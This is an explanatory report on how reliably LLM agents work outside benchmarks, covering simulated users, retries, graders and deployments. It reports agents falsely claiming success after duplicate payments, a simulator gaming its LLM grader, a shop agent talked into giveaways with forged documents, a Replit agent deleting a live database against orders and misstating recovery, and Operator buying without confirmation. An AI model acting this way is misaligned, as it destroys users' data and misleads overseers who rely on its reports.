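Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested changes in the surroundings instead of broken tools. In their game, an agent must collect three pieces of a key on a square grid and leave through a door. It sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, it may misread up to 20% of those cells, and up to 10% of its moves fail. Some tiles have hidden effects that the agent can discover only by trying them. It can also use energy to see further or reveal hidden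 tiles.

The game also changes during play. Dangerous tiles can spread. Every 25 steps, conditions such as the reliability of movement may shift, and every 50 steps the game moves the agent elsewhere. At step 100 the agent's own abilities change, so moves may fail more often or looking around may carry a larger penalty. Each of five models played 50 random games on each of three grid sizes.

| Model | Games won, 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
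|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Strategy seems to have mattered. Qwen3 used its energy early by trying tiles with little information. GPT-5 mini used energy early on to look around, and its wins took the fewest steps, although it won fewer games than the other leading models on the two smaller grids.

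The results are weak evidence about recovery from change in particular, because the main comparison doesn't include the same games played without changes. On the smallest grid, the four stronger models took 23 to 43 steps on average to win, so many of their wins probably came before the agent was first moved, and long before its abilities changed. The game's log also recorded shifts in conditions, which made them easier to notice than they would often be in real use.

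A 100% win rate is also unrealistic. By default, a map starts with only two of the three key pieces in view or within reach. The third must come from a hidden tile or from one of two special tiles, which each yield a piece at most half the time. A perfect player that found nothing under the hidden tiles would therefore lose a quarter of its games.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one difficulty at a time and got some surprising results. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it was moved every ten steps, perhaps because this let it explore without using extra steps. But each result comes from only five games. A model with a 50% chance of winning each game has a 19% chance of winning at least four out of five, so the surprises may be luck. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may play much better.

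### Retries, and the danger of paying twice

Developers can train agents to recover, but several remedies work at run time without retraining. The simplest is to retry a failed call up to a fixed limit. If calls fail independently 20% of the time, three retries reduce the failure rate to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Retries don't help during a long outage. They also don't help with silent errors, such as a false delivery date, because the call appears to succeed and so isn't retried.

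Retrying a lookup is harmless, but retrying a payment can charge or refund a customer twice. *RetryBench* (2026), which tests this problem, distinguishes three cases when a call times out: the call failed, it is still running, or it finished but doesn't show up in later lookups. A plain retry is safe only if the call failed.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents repeat actions by mistake. The study used six simulated services, including billing and email, and nine models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If an action had succeeded but the confirmation got lost, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually looked it up before retrying. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. But if the original request was still running and took effect 90 seconds later, the lookup found nothing, and the strongest models repeated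 the action in 56% of runs. (These rates apply to runs with the fault in question, so they don't show how often real customers pay twice.)

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request can take. Suppose one refund request is lost and another will go through in two hours. Until then, every lookup gives the same result for both. An agent that retries the lost request after an hour will also retry the slow one, and that customer will get two refunds.

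Waiting works well when the delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, agents that had to wait two minutes before checking performed the action exactly once in 99% of runs, compared with 39% normally. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even an hour's wait raised the rate only from 34% to 84%, and the average task took 50 minutes.

The better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service recognise a repeated request. If the agent sends the same refund twice with the same key, the service pays it once. When Li's services accepted keys for every action that needed one, agents used them in 98% of runs with faults, and the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry.

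A program can also create the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the request's contents and the time period. But if the agent words its second request differently, or sends it in the next time period, the key changes and no longer protects against a duplicate. It is safer to create the key once for each intended payment and store it.

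Automatic retries in the software around the agent can repeat actions before the model has seen any error. In Li's test, this cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. In 90% of runs with a repeated action, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its report didn't reveal the problem.

### Checks on tool output and second sources

A program can reject a tool result that is impossible, such as a negative price or a delivery date before the order date. It can also prompt the model to judge whether a result makes sense, as part of the warning in Zhu and colleagues' test did. The warning raised average success across the four kinds of fault from 22% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 26% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of that gain may come from the warning's other instructions, such as when to stop. Zhu and colleagues describe using the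 warning only on tasks with faults, so their results don't show how often it would lead an agent to reject good data.

Such checks miss errors that look reasonable. If the order tool returns $79 instead of $89, the agent can catch the error only by comparing the amount with another source, such as the customer's receipt. Checking a second source takes extra time, and if the two disagree, the agent still has to work out which is right.

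Two sources can also share a mistake. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. But if the receipt and the order record both come from the same faulty database, both can be wrong 5% of the time. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying failure rates without evidence of independence. They note that agents built on the same model often fail together, so a second copy of the refund agent may be poor at catching the first one's errors.

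Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge could have caught the mistake in 74% of the agents' failed runs by reading the evidence they had ignored, a higher share than for any other remedy the researchers considered. But nobody has rerun those tasks with such a judge, and an agent might still fail to repair a mistake after the judge catches it.

### Checkpoints and undo

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's notes, files or other data that a program can restore after a mistake. It is most useful when the damage is recent and the agent will do something different the second time. In Wang and colleagues' sample, going back to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

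The shop can also undo only what it controls. It can restore its own database, but it can't unsend an email. A restored agent may also have no record that it paid the $89, and so pay again. The shop therefore has to keep the list of payments and messages outside the checkpoint, where restoring the agent won't erase it. A second action can sometimes compensate for the first, as when the shop refunds a duplicate charge, but the customer may have been overdrawn in the meantime.

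### Handing over to a person

An agent can also stop and ask a person when its confidence is low. Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behaviour if the agent lacks the evidence to continue. Li's results show that this can be useful. When the strongest models could not look up whether an action had gone through, they asked a human operator in 87% of runs and repeated the action in only 13%. When a lookup was available, they usually relied on it instead of asking, and repeated the action in 28% to 31% of runs because the lookup could miss a request that was still running.

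Extra protection can even discourage an agent from asking for help. Li added a program that checked for an existing payment before allowing a retry, and told the model about the check. The check couldn't detect requests that were still running either. In those cases, GPT-6 Sol asked for help in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and repeated actions rose from 50% to 71%.

A confidence threshold helps only if the agent's confidence falls when something is wrong. In 80% of Li's runs with a repeated action, the agent reported success and listed nothing as uncertain, so a rule based on its stated doubts would not have called in a person. Poor confidence estimates can also waste people's time. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 30% of one system's work and 39% of the other's.

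The person can miss the problem too. In a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent, also cited by Wang and colleagues, participants felt confident but overlooked silent faults because they ran general checks rather than looking for specific faults. A colleague who takes over the $89 refund needs to know that a payment timed out and may still go through. If the agent reports only that it is unsure, the colleague may press "refund" again.

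## Simulated users and automatic graders compared with people

Like τ-bench, many benchmarks for software agents use a simulated customer and an automatic grader, mainly because they cost less than people. One study described below needed more than 15,000 conversations to compare 31 simulated customers, and its budget covered only 495 conversations with people. Reinforcement learning also needs many conversations.

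An unrealistic simulator can make an agent look better than it is, for example when simulated customers give information that real customers often leave out. Suppose the refund agent finds the right order 99% of the time when the customer gives an order number, and 85% of the time when she doesn't. If 90% of simulated customers give the number but only 40% of real customers do, the agent finds 97.6% of orders in simulation and 90.6% with real customers.

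In training, the agent also learns habits that suit the simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) treat the user as the source of the transition probabilities, because the user's reply determines what the assistant faces next. They trained copies of a small chat assistant with different simulators, all built from the same language model. One simulator only had instructions to play a user, while another had extra training on real people's messages to chatbots.

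In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons with the untrained version, which is no measurable gain. The assistant trained with the simulator that had learned from human messages won 58%. Both assistants had improved their scores with their own simulators, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen progress in both. The assistants held open-ended conversations and did not use tools.

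### The same 165 tasks with people and with simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the 165 original τ-bench tasks, three for each task. Each participant read a script, chatted with the agent, GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

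By τ-bench's automatic check, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and 77.8% of those with the simulator that produced the highest rate. The gap was smaller for other simulators, but most general-purpose models used as simulators produced higher success rates than people did. With 495 human conversations, chance could move the human figure by about four points either way, so chance doesn't explain the largest gaps.

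Four of the simulators were trained specifically to imitate people, and the agent did worse with all four than with real participants. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to these simulators' trouble following complicated scripts. A simulator can therefore make a benchmark harder without making it more realistic.

### How simulated customers behave

The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

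| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a different request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give more information and give it earlier. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences, added that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained simulators, included 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers or email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people.

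Simulators erred in different directions. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people, even when its script was clear. UserLM-8B hedged less than half as often as people and expressed certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

When the agent opened the wrong airline reservation, a participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and moved on to another request. However, Zhou and colleagues' evidence about reactions to errors is indirect, because they counted words and phrases in all of the customer's messages, not just those that followed an agent's mistake.

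They conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode". That is plausible for the general-purpose models, but the study doesn't show which of the simulators' habits raise the agent's success rate. UserLM-8B volunteered far more identifiers than people did, yet the agent did worse with it. Changing one habit at a time, such as how early the simulated customer gives an order number, would be a better test.

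### A second comparison, across dialects and countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with an older agent, GPT-4o, and participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer and counting the successes.

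Across these levels, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with the simulator, by design, and 45.2% of the time with US participants. The overall difference is small because larger differences at individual levels partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs.

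Part of this pattern probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that solves a task 31% of the time has a 16% chance of failing five runs in a row, so some tasks may be in the hardest group by chance. New simulated runs of the same 18 tasks would show how much of the difference remains. This problem affects Zhou and colleagues' comparison less because they averaged difficulty over all their simulators.

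The agent succeeded with 50.6% of White participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The simulator's success rates were off by an average of 20 points for the second group and 12 for the first. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

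Scores also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same GPT-4o agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### People who play a part

Neither study observed customers with a real problem, and participants can make mistakes that real customers wouldn't. A customer with broken headphones knows she wants the refund on her card, but a participant may overlook that line in a script. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with the simulator. If many of the participants' mistakes came from playing a role, agents would do better with real customers than these studies suggest, and the gap between simulators and reality would be smaller.

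Other features of the studies could make the gap look too small. A paid participant loses nothing if the refund fails and may stay calmer than someone who is really missing $89. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which participants played their parts badly, which may have removed some of the messiest ones. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

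The results also cover a narrow range of people and agents. Zhou and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. The researchers repeated part of the study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the five simulators they tested ranked in roughly the same order as before, but no people took part. The tasks include the vague scripts and wrong answer keys that Cuadron and colleagues found. People and simulators faced the same tasks but may have interpreted vague scripts differently, so the flaws could still affect the comparison.

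### When the customer and the automatic check disagree

Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study also reported whether the agent had completed their task. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures. They judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those the check had marked as successes.

Customers were slightly more likely to report success when the agent had failed the check (71%) than when it had passed (67%). These percentages imply that the check's result differed from the customer's report in roughly 230 of the 495 conversations. Comparing only the overall success rates would hide this disagreement, because they were close, at 64% for the check and about 68% for the customers.

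Wrong answer keys explain some of this, but there may be other reasons. A customer can't see the database, so she may believe a refund went to the right card when it didn't. A participant who forgot half of the script may be satisfied when the agent completes the other half, but the check requires both.

The two measures also disagree when an agent correctly refuses a request. Some survey answers said that the task had failed because of a company policy, which the agent had clearly explained, and the check passed 81% of those conversations. If the shop's rules forbid a refund, a check of those rules should pass an agent that refuses it, although Zhou and colleagues criticise the check for passing conversations that customers experienced as bad.

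A language model is not an obvious replacement for either measure. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey for the same conversations, it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task and much more generous about the experience. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, it rated the agent an average of 1.11 points higher than the people who had talked to the agent did.

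### Which judgement should count

Suppose a customer's headphones arrived 36 days ago, the shop allows refunds for 30 days, and the agent gives her a refund anyway. She is delighted and may not know the rule exists, but the shop should count this as a failure because the agent broke a rule and the shop bears the cost. If agents were scored only on customer ratings, an agent that refunded everyone would get excellent scores, and training on those ratings would teach agents to do that.

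But the customer knows things that the database doesn't record, such as what she wanted and whether she understood the agent's explanation. An answer key can also be too narrow. If it lists only a refund as correct, the agent fails even when the customer happily accepts a replacement that the rules allow.

It therefore makes sense to check first whether the outcome was allowed, then use the customer's judgement to compare allowed outcomes. Correct refusals need their own category, because counting them as ordinary successes hides customers' unhappiness, and counting them as failures penalises the agent for following the rules.

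This approach assumes that the rules are acceptable. If the law entitles the customer to a refund for faulty goods after 30 days, an agent that refuses her one has followed the shop's rule and still treated her wrongly. Neither the database nor a satisfaction survey would reliably reveal this problem, so someone has to review the rules too.

### What the User-Sim Index measures

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index (USI):

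USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 measure how closely the simulator matches people in style, information, clarification and reactions. For each habit, such as polite wording, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. For very short messages, the rates of 1.0% and 29.0% give a score of 7. Each of D1 to D4 is the average over several habits.

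Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five difficulty groups, take the absolute difference in each group, and average the differences, giving more weight to groups with more tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

The row for people in the table shows how well different groups of participants matched one another. The "Success rates" column is 100 × (1 − ECE).

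| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Survey | Success rates | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 75.3 | 71.5 | 56.3 | 74.6 | 88.3 | 71.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 91.9 | 60.3 |

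DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best overall score of the 31 simulators, although it matched people's style poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked fourth from the bottom, but it reproduced people's success rates as well as one group of participants reproduced another's. A shop that only wants to estimate its agent's success rate might reasonably prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet to DeepSeek-V3.1. The risk is that a simulator that behaves so differently from people may match their success rates because its errors cancel out, and they might not cancel out with another agent.

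The index also compares averages over many conversations, so it can miss a simulated customer who pursues the wrong goal in an ordinary tone. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulator. For example, they told it to approve broken work or favour one agent, or they replaced the user's goal. The behavioural part of the index detected none of the faults. Three other sets of measures each detected five or six.

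This was a hard test for the index, because its designers made it for customer service and the test used projects such as building web apps. The team's own measures detected all ten faults, but the team had also chosen the faults. Some scores on those measures still rose when simulated users quit too early, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real people and cutting its conversations short made them look more human.

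### Better instructions

The simplest remedy is to instruct the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using new instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
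| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| ECE (lower is better) | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| USI | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

GPT-5-mini became less polite and gave less information early on, as intended. But it now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people, and it showed less emotion despite the instruction to show more. Its overall score fell by six points, and the agent's success rates moved further from its success rates with people.

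The experiment tested one set of instructions on one model, with only 50 tasks. With standard instructions, GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.10 on the full set of tasks and 0.18 on these 50, so the choice of tasks alone can change the result considerably. Seshadri and colleagues found that a narrower instruction, telling simulated customers to be less polite, reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulator had represented worst.

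### Simulators trained on human conversations

Newer simulators learn from large collections of human conversation. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a relatively small model, with 8 billion parameters, on 21.4 million human interactions. On τ-bench it scored 93.2 for reactions, close to people's 93.5. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored slightly higher on the full index because of its survey answers and success rates. Several of the OdysSim researchers had also designed the index.

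A simulator trained on automatic scores can learn to exploit the scoring. During training on social conversations, the *OdysSim* model learned to insert statements that its relationship with the other speaker deserved a perfect score, because a language model was grading the relationship. In another exercise, which deducted points for mistakes, it fell back on replies such as "I'm fine". The researchers had to add a detector for the first behavior and change the scoring to stop the second.

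In *MIMESIS* (October 2026), Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta trained a simulator on human conversations, including some in which users had explained what they were thinking. They then rewarded it for showing 13 awkward habits, such as adding requirements late or not answering the agent's questions. On the index without its survey part, MIMESIS-9B scored 80.2, the *OdysSim* model 80.4, GPT-5.5 76.7 and people 91.8. MIMESIS-9B came closest to people's success rates, with an ECE of 0.069, but scored only 52 for style.

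Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users and with 82% to 84% of customers simulated by three leading general-purpose models. With the trained simulators, its success rate was within about ten points of the rate with real users. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with real users when the agent was GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from comparing two different agents. GPT-5.5 might also succeed with more than 63.6% of real users, in which case a simulator that produced that rate would be harder to serve than real users are.

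Agents trained with MIMESIS-9B as the simulated user scored an average of 29.5 across nine simulators not used in their training, against 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. This is promising because, in Suh and colleagues' experiment, the assistant that did best with unfamiliar simulators also did best with people. But the agents trained with MIMESIS-9B were not tested with people, and all nine simulators were language models that may be unrealistic in the same ways.

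## Evidence from deployment

The participants in the τ-bench studies were playing customers, so even those comparisons do not show how agents perform in real use. Direct evidence of a sim-to-real gap requires the same agent, comparable tasks and the same scoring in both simulation and real use, and few companies publish both sets of results. A low score on a realistic benchmark does not establish a gap, because the tasks may be hard or the grading strict.

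### A simulated shop and a real one

One of the closest pairs of simulated and real-world tests comes from Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulation in which a language model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. The model emails suppliers, sets prices, restocks and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844.

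In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a slightly newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800 in roughly a month.

Some of the agent's mistakes came up in ordinary business. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Other losses came from Anthropic employees who talked the agent into discounts and free items. Anthropic acknowledged that these employees had tried from the start to make it misbehave. Only the losses from ordinary business count towards a gap caused by everyday conditions. Anthropic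 traced the steepest fall in net worth to the metal cubes, so bad pricing seems to have mattered a good deal.

The second versions of Vending-Bench and Project Vend are better to compare, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in both. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year of trading, with late deliveries and suppliers that overcharge or go out of business. Sonnet 4.5 turned $500 into about $3,800 on average. In the second phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company used Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

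This does not show that the gap is zero. The two shops had different stock, starting money and opening periods, so their profits are not comparable. Anthropic also gave the real agent better tools, including records of what each item cost, and required it to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. The improvement could come from the model, the tools or the new procedures. A cleaner test would replay the real shop's requests in the simulator, with the same model and tools, and compare the profit on each request.

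Deliberate tricks still worked. In late 2025, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the agent running a similar machine in their newsroom to give away its stock, partly by showing it forged company documents. The machine ended more than $1,000 in debt. This is evidence about security, but an episode in Anthropic's shop is more relevant to the simulator. An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for delivery in January, and the agent supported the idea until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The simulator scores only money, so an agent can do very well there without checking whether a deal is legal.

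### Code that passes the tests

Software has better paired data, because maintainers (who decide which changes enter a project) can judge the same work that an automatic test has graded. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark, gives an agent a real past problem from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on its solution. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes. It estimated in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

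That estimate adjusts for the maintainers' strictness, since they approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted. If they approved 34% of an agent's passing changes, the adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50%. A company whose agent scores 70% on the benchmark might then expect about 35% of the agent's changes to be as acceptable as a human contributor's.

This comparison uses the same agent, task and finished code throughout and changes only the judge. It therefore measures how much the automatic score leaves out, such as code quality or damage elsewhere in the program, and not how the agent copes with a new environment. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor normally would. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

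An earlier METR study from 2025 used 18 tasks that developers had faced in their own projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to use without further work. The 38% is very uncertain because there were so few tasks, but the gap between passing tests and being ready to use is in the same direction as in the larger study.

### ShellBench and its cluttered workspaces

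Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) brought testing closer to everyday use with *ShellBench*. They sorted more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants into groups and had a language model write a typical scenario for each group. Developers then built a workspace around each scenario, with emails, receipts, calendars, chat logs and out-of-date records. The 90 tasks that a language model grades have a median of 188 files, and the typical request is 43 words long.

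The benchmark, launched in November 2026, has 100 tasks. The December revision of the paper covers 84,600 attempts by 19 models in five harnesses. A harness is the software through which a model reads files and takes actions.

| | Average attempt | At least one of three attempts | All three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, the best model on average | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| All combinations of model and harness | 42.9% | 59.9% | 26.5% |

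If GPT-6 Astra had a 62.5% chance of passing each task, it would pass all three attempts only 24% of the time. It actually did so 48.8% of the time, which means that it passes some tasks dependably and rarely passes others. In about a quarter of the groups of three attempts, the result differed between attempts. Koc (2026) cautions in the launch announcement, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, that the judge may cause some of this variation.

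An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and this strictness explains many failures. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant that suits everyone's budget, schedule and diet. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that a private party has booked it that evening. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported it. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%. The user had asked for the sources, so omitting them is a mistake, but the clutter didn't necessarily cause it.

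The language model that graded most of the tasks also makes mistakes. People who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. These rates don't apply directly to the whole benchmark because the sample wasn't a simple random sample. But if an answer must meet every criterion to pass, a grader that wrongly failed 2% of criteria would reject about 15% of perfect answers to a task with eight criteria.

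Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, takes the results as a warning that agents may be less reliable than common benchmarks suggest. That may be true, but ShellBench uses different tasks and stricter grading than those benchmarks. Its main results include no runs of the same tasks in tidy workspaces, so they don't give the robustness ratio R. They also don't give the gap G, because they include no real users. Reviewers considered difficulty when selecting tasks, and real requests probably include more easy ones. Some workspaces contain phishing emails, which are attacks rather than everyday distortions.

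ShellBench could provide one of the two results needed for each comparison. Running the agents on copies of its workspaces without the outdated and conflicting files would show how much those files lower the agents' scores. Giving the same agents to volunteers to use with their own files, and grading the results by similar criteria, would show how well scores in the invented workspaces predict performance in real use.

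The results do show that "the same agent" has to mean the same harness and reasoning setting, as well as the same model. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in one harness, Hermes, and 53.2% in another, Claude Code. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 50.5% at its lowest reasoning setting and 66.4% at its highest. A company that tested a model in one configuration and released it in another could lose more than ten percentage points from that change alone.

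### Waymo's freeway suspension

Driverless cars have the longest public record of any deployed agent. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

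A construction closure is an ordinary distortion, since it isn't meant to fool cars and human drivers can usually follow it. The problem was already known. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, after which Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. According to the department, the cars still entered construction zones after those corrections, so any checks Waymo ran on them did not predict how the cars would behave at every real closure. Outsiders cannot measure the sim-to-real gap without matching results from Waymo's simulator.

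Over 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Results for reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

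Both sets of facts can be true, because an average gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose a car has 0.62 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions and 50 per million in unusual ones, which make up one mile in a thousand. Its overall rate is

0.999 × 0.62 + 0.001 × 50 ≈ 0.67,

the same as Waymo's. This invented car would be 13 times as dangerous in unusual conditions as an average human driver is overall, and would still have 82% fewer injury crashes.

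The crash figures also leave out the behaviour that worried the regulator. A car that drives into a closure and stops without hitting anything is not counted, even if it came close to a road worker. Cars that run the same software can also share a weakness, so one fault can make every such car that passes misread the same cones. Three human drivers are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day unless the cones are very badly placed.

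The 82% figure also comes from different roads. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets and excludes freeways from the human figures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the institute's study covered no driverless freeway driving either, although freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. It adds that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers the number of people who can be hurt. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Sataua interviewed, noted that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles partly reflect a system no longer on the road.

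Waymo's street record is still strong evidence that an agent can work well outside a simulator, but it is not direct evidence that the car can drive through a freeway closure. To show that, Waymo would need results from many real closures, including whether the car took the right path and whether it crashed.

### Three incidents that people often cite

Writers on AI agents often use three well-known failures as examples of fragility. They fit the definition of robustness poorly.

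In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly reported that he could not get the data back. The agent attributed the deletion to panicking after a query returned no results. If so, an unexpected tool response contributed to the deletion, and poor robustness was part of the problem. But a language model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence, and there is no comparison with a run in which the query worked. The clearer failures were that the agent broke an explicit instruction and had permission to delete live data. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use during development from live ones.

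In February 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites for people, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees, without asking for the confirmation that OpenAI had meant it to get before a purchase. The request was clear and the shopping site worked. This was a failure of safety in the narrow sense that Rabanser and colleagues use.

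In March 2024, reporters at *The Markup* found that New York City's chatbot for business owners gave false legal advice. It said employers could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city. The reporters asked plain questions, so the fault was poor accuracy under clean conditions. The chatbot was also not an agent, since it only answered questions.

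Repeating the task without the suspected distortion is a useful check for any incident like these. If the agent still buys the eggs, making it more tolerant of typos or timeouts will not help.

### Where deployment has gone well

Some agents have done very large jobs in real use. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from about 535,000 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, the project is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents fail outside benchmarks.

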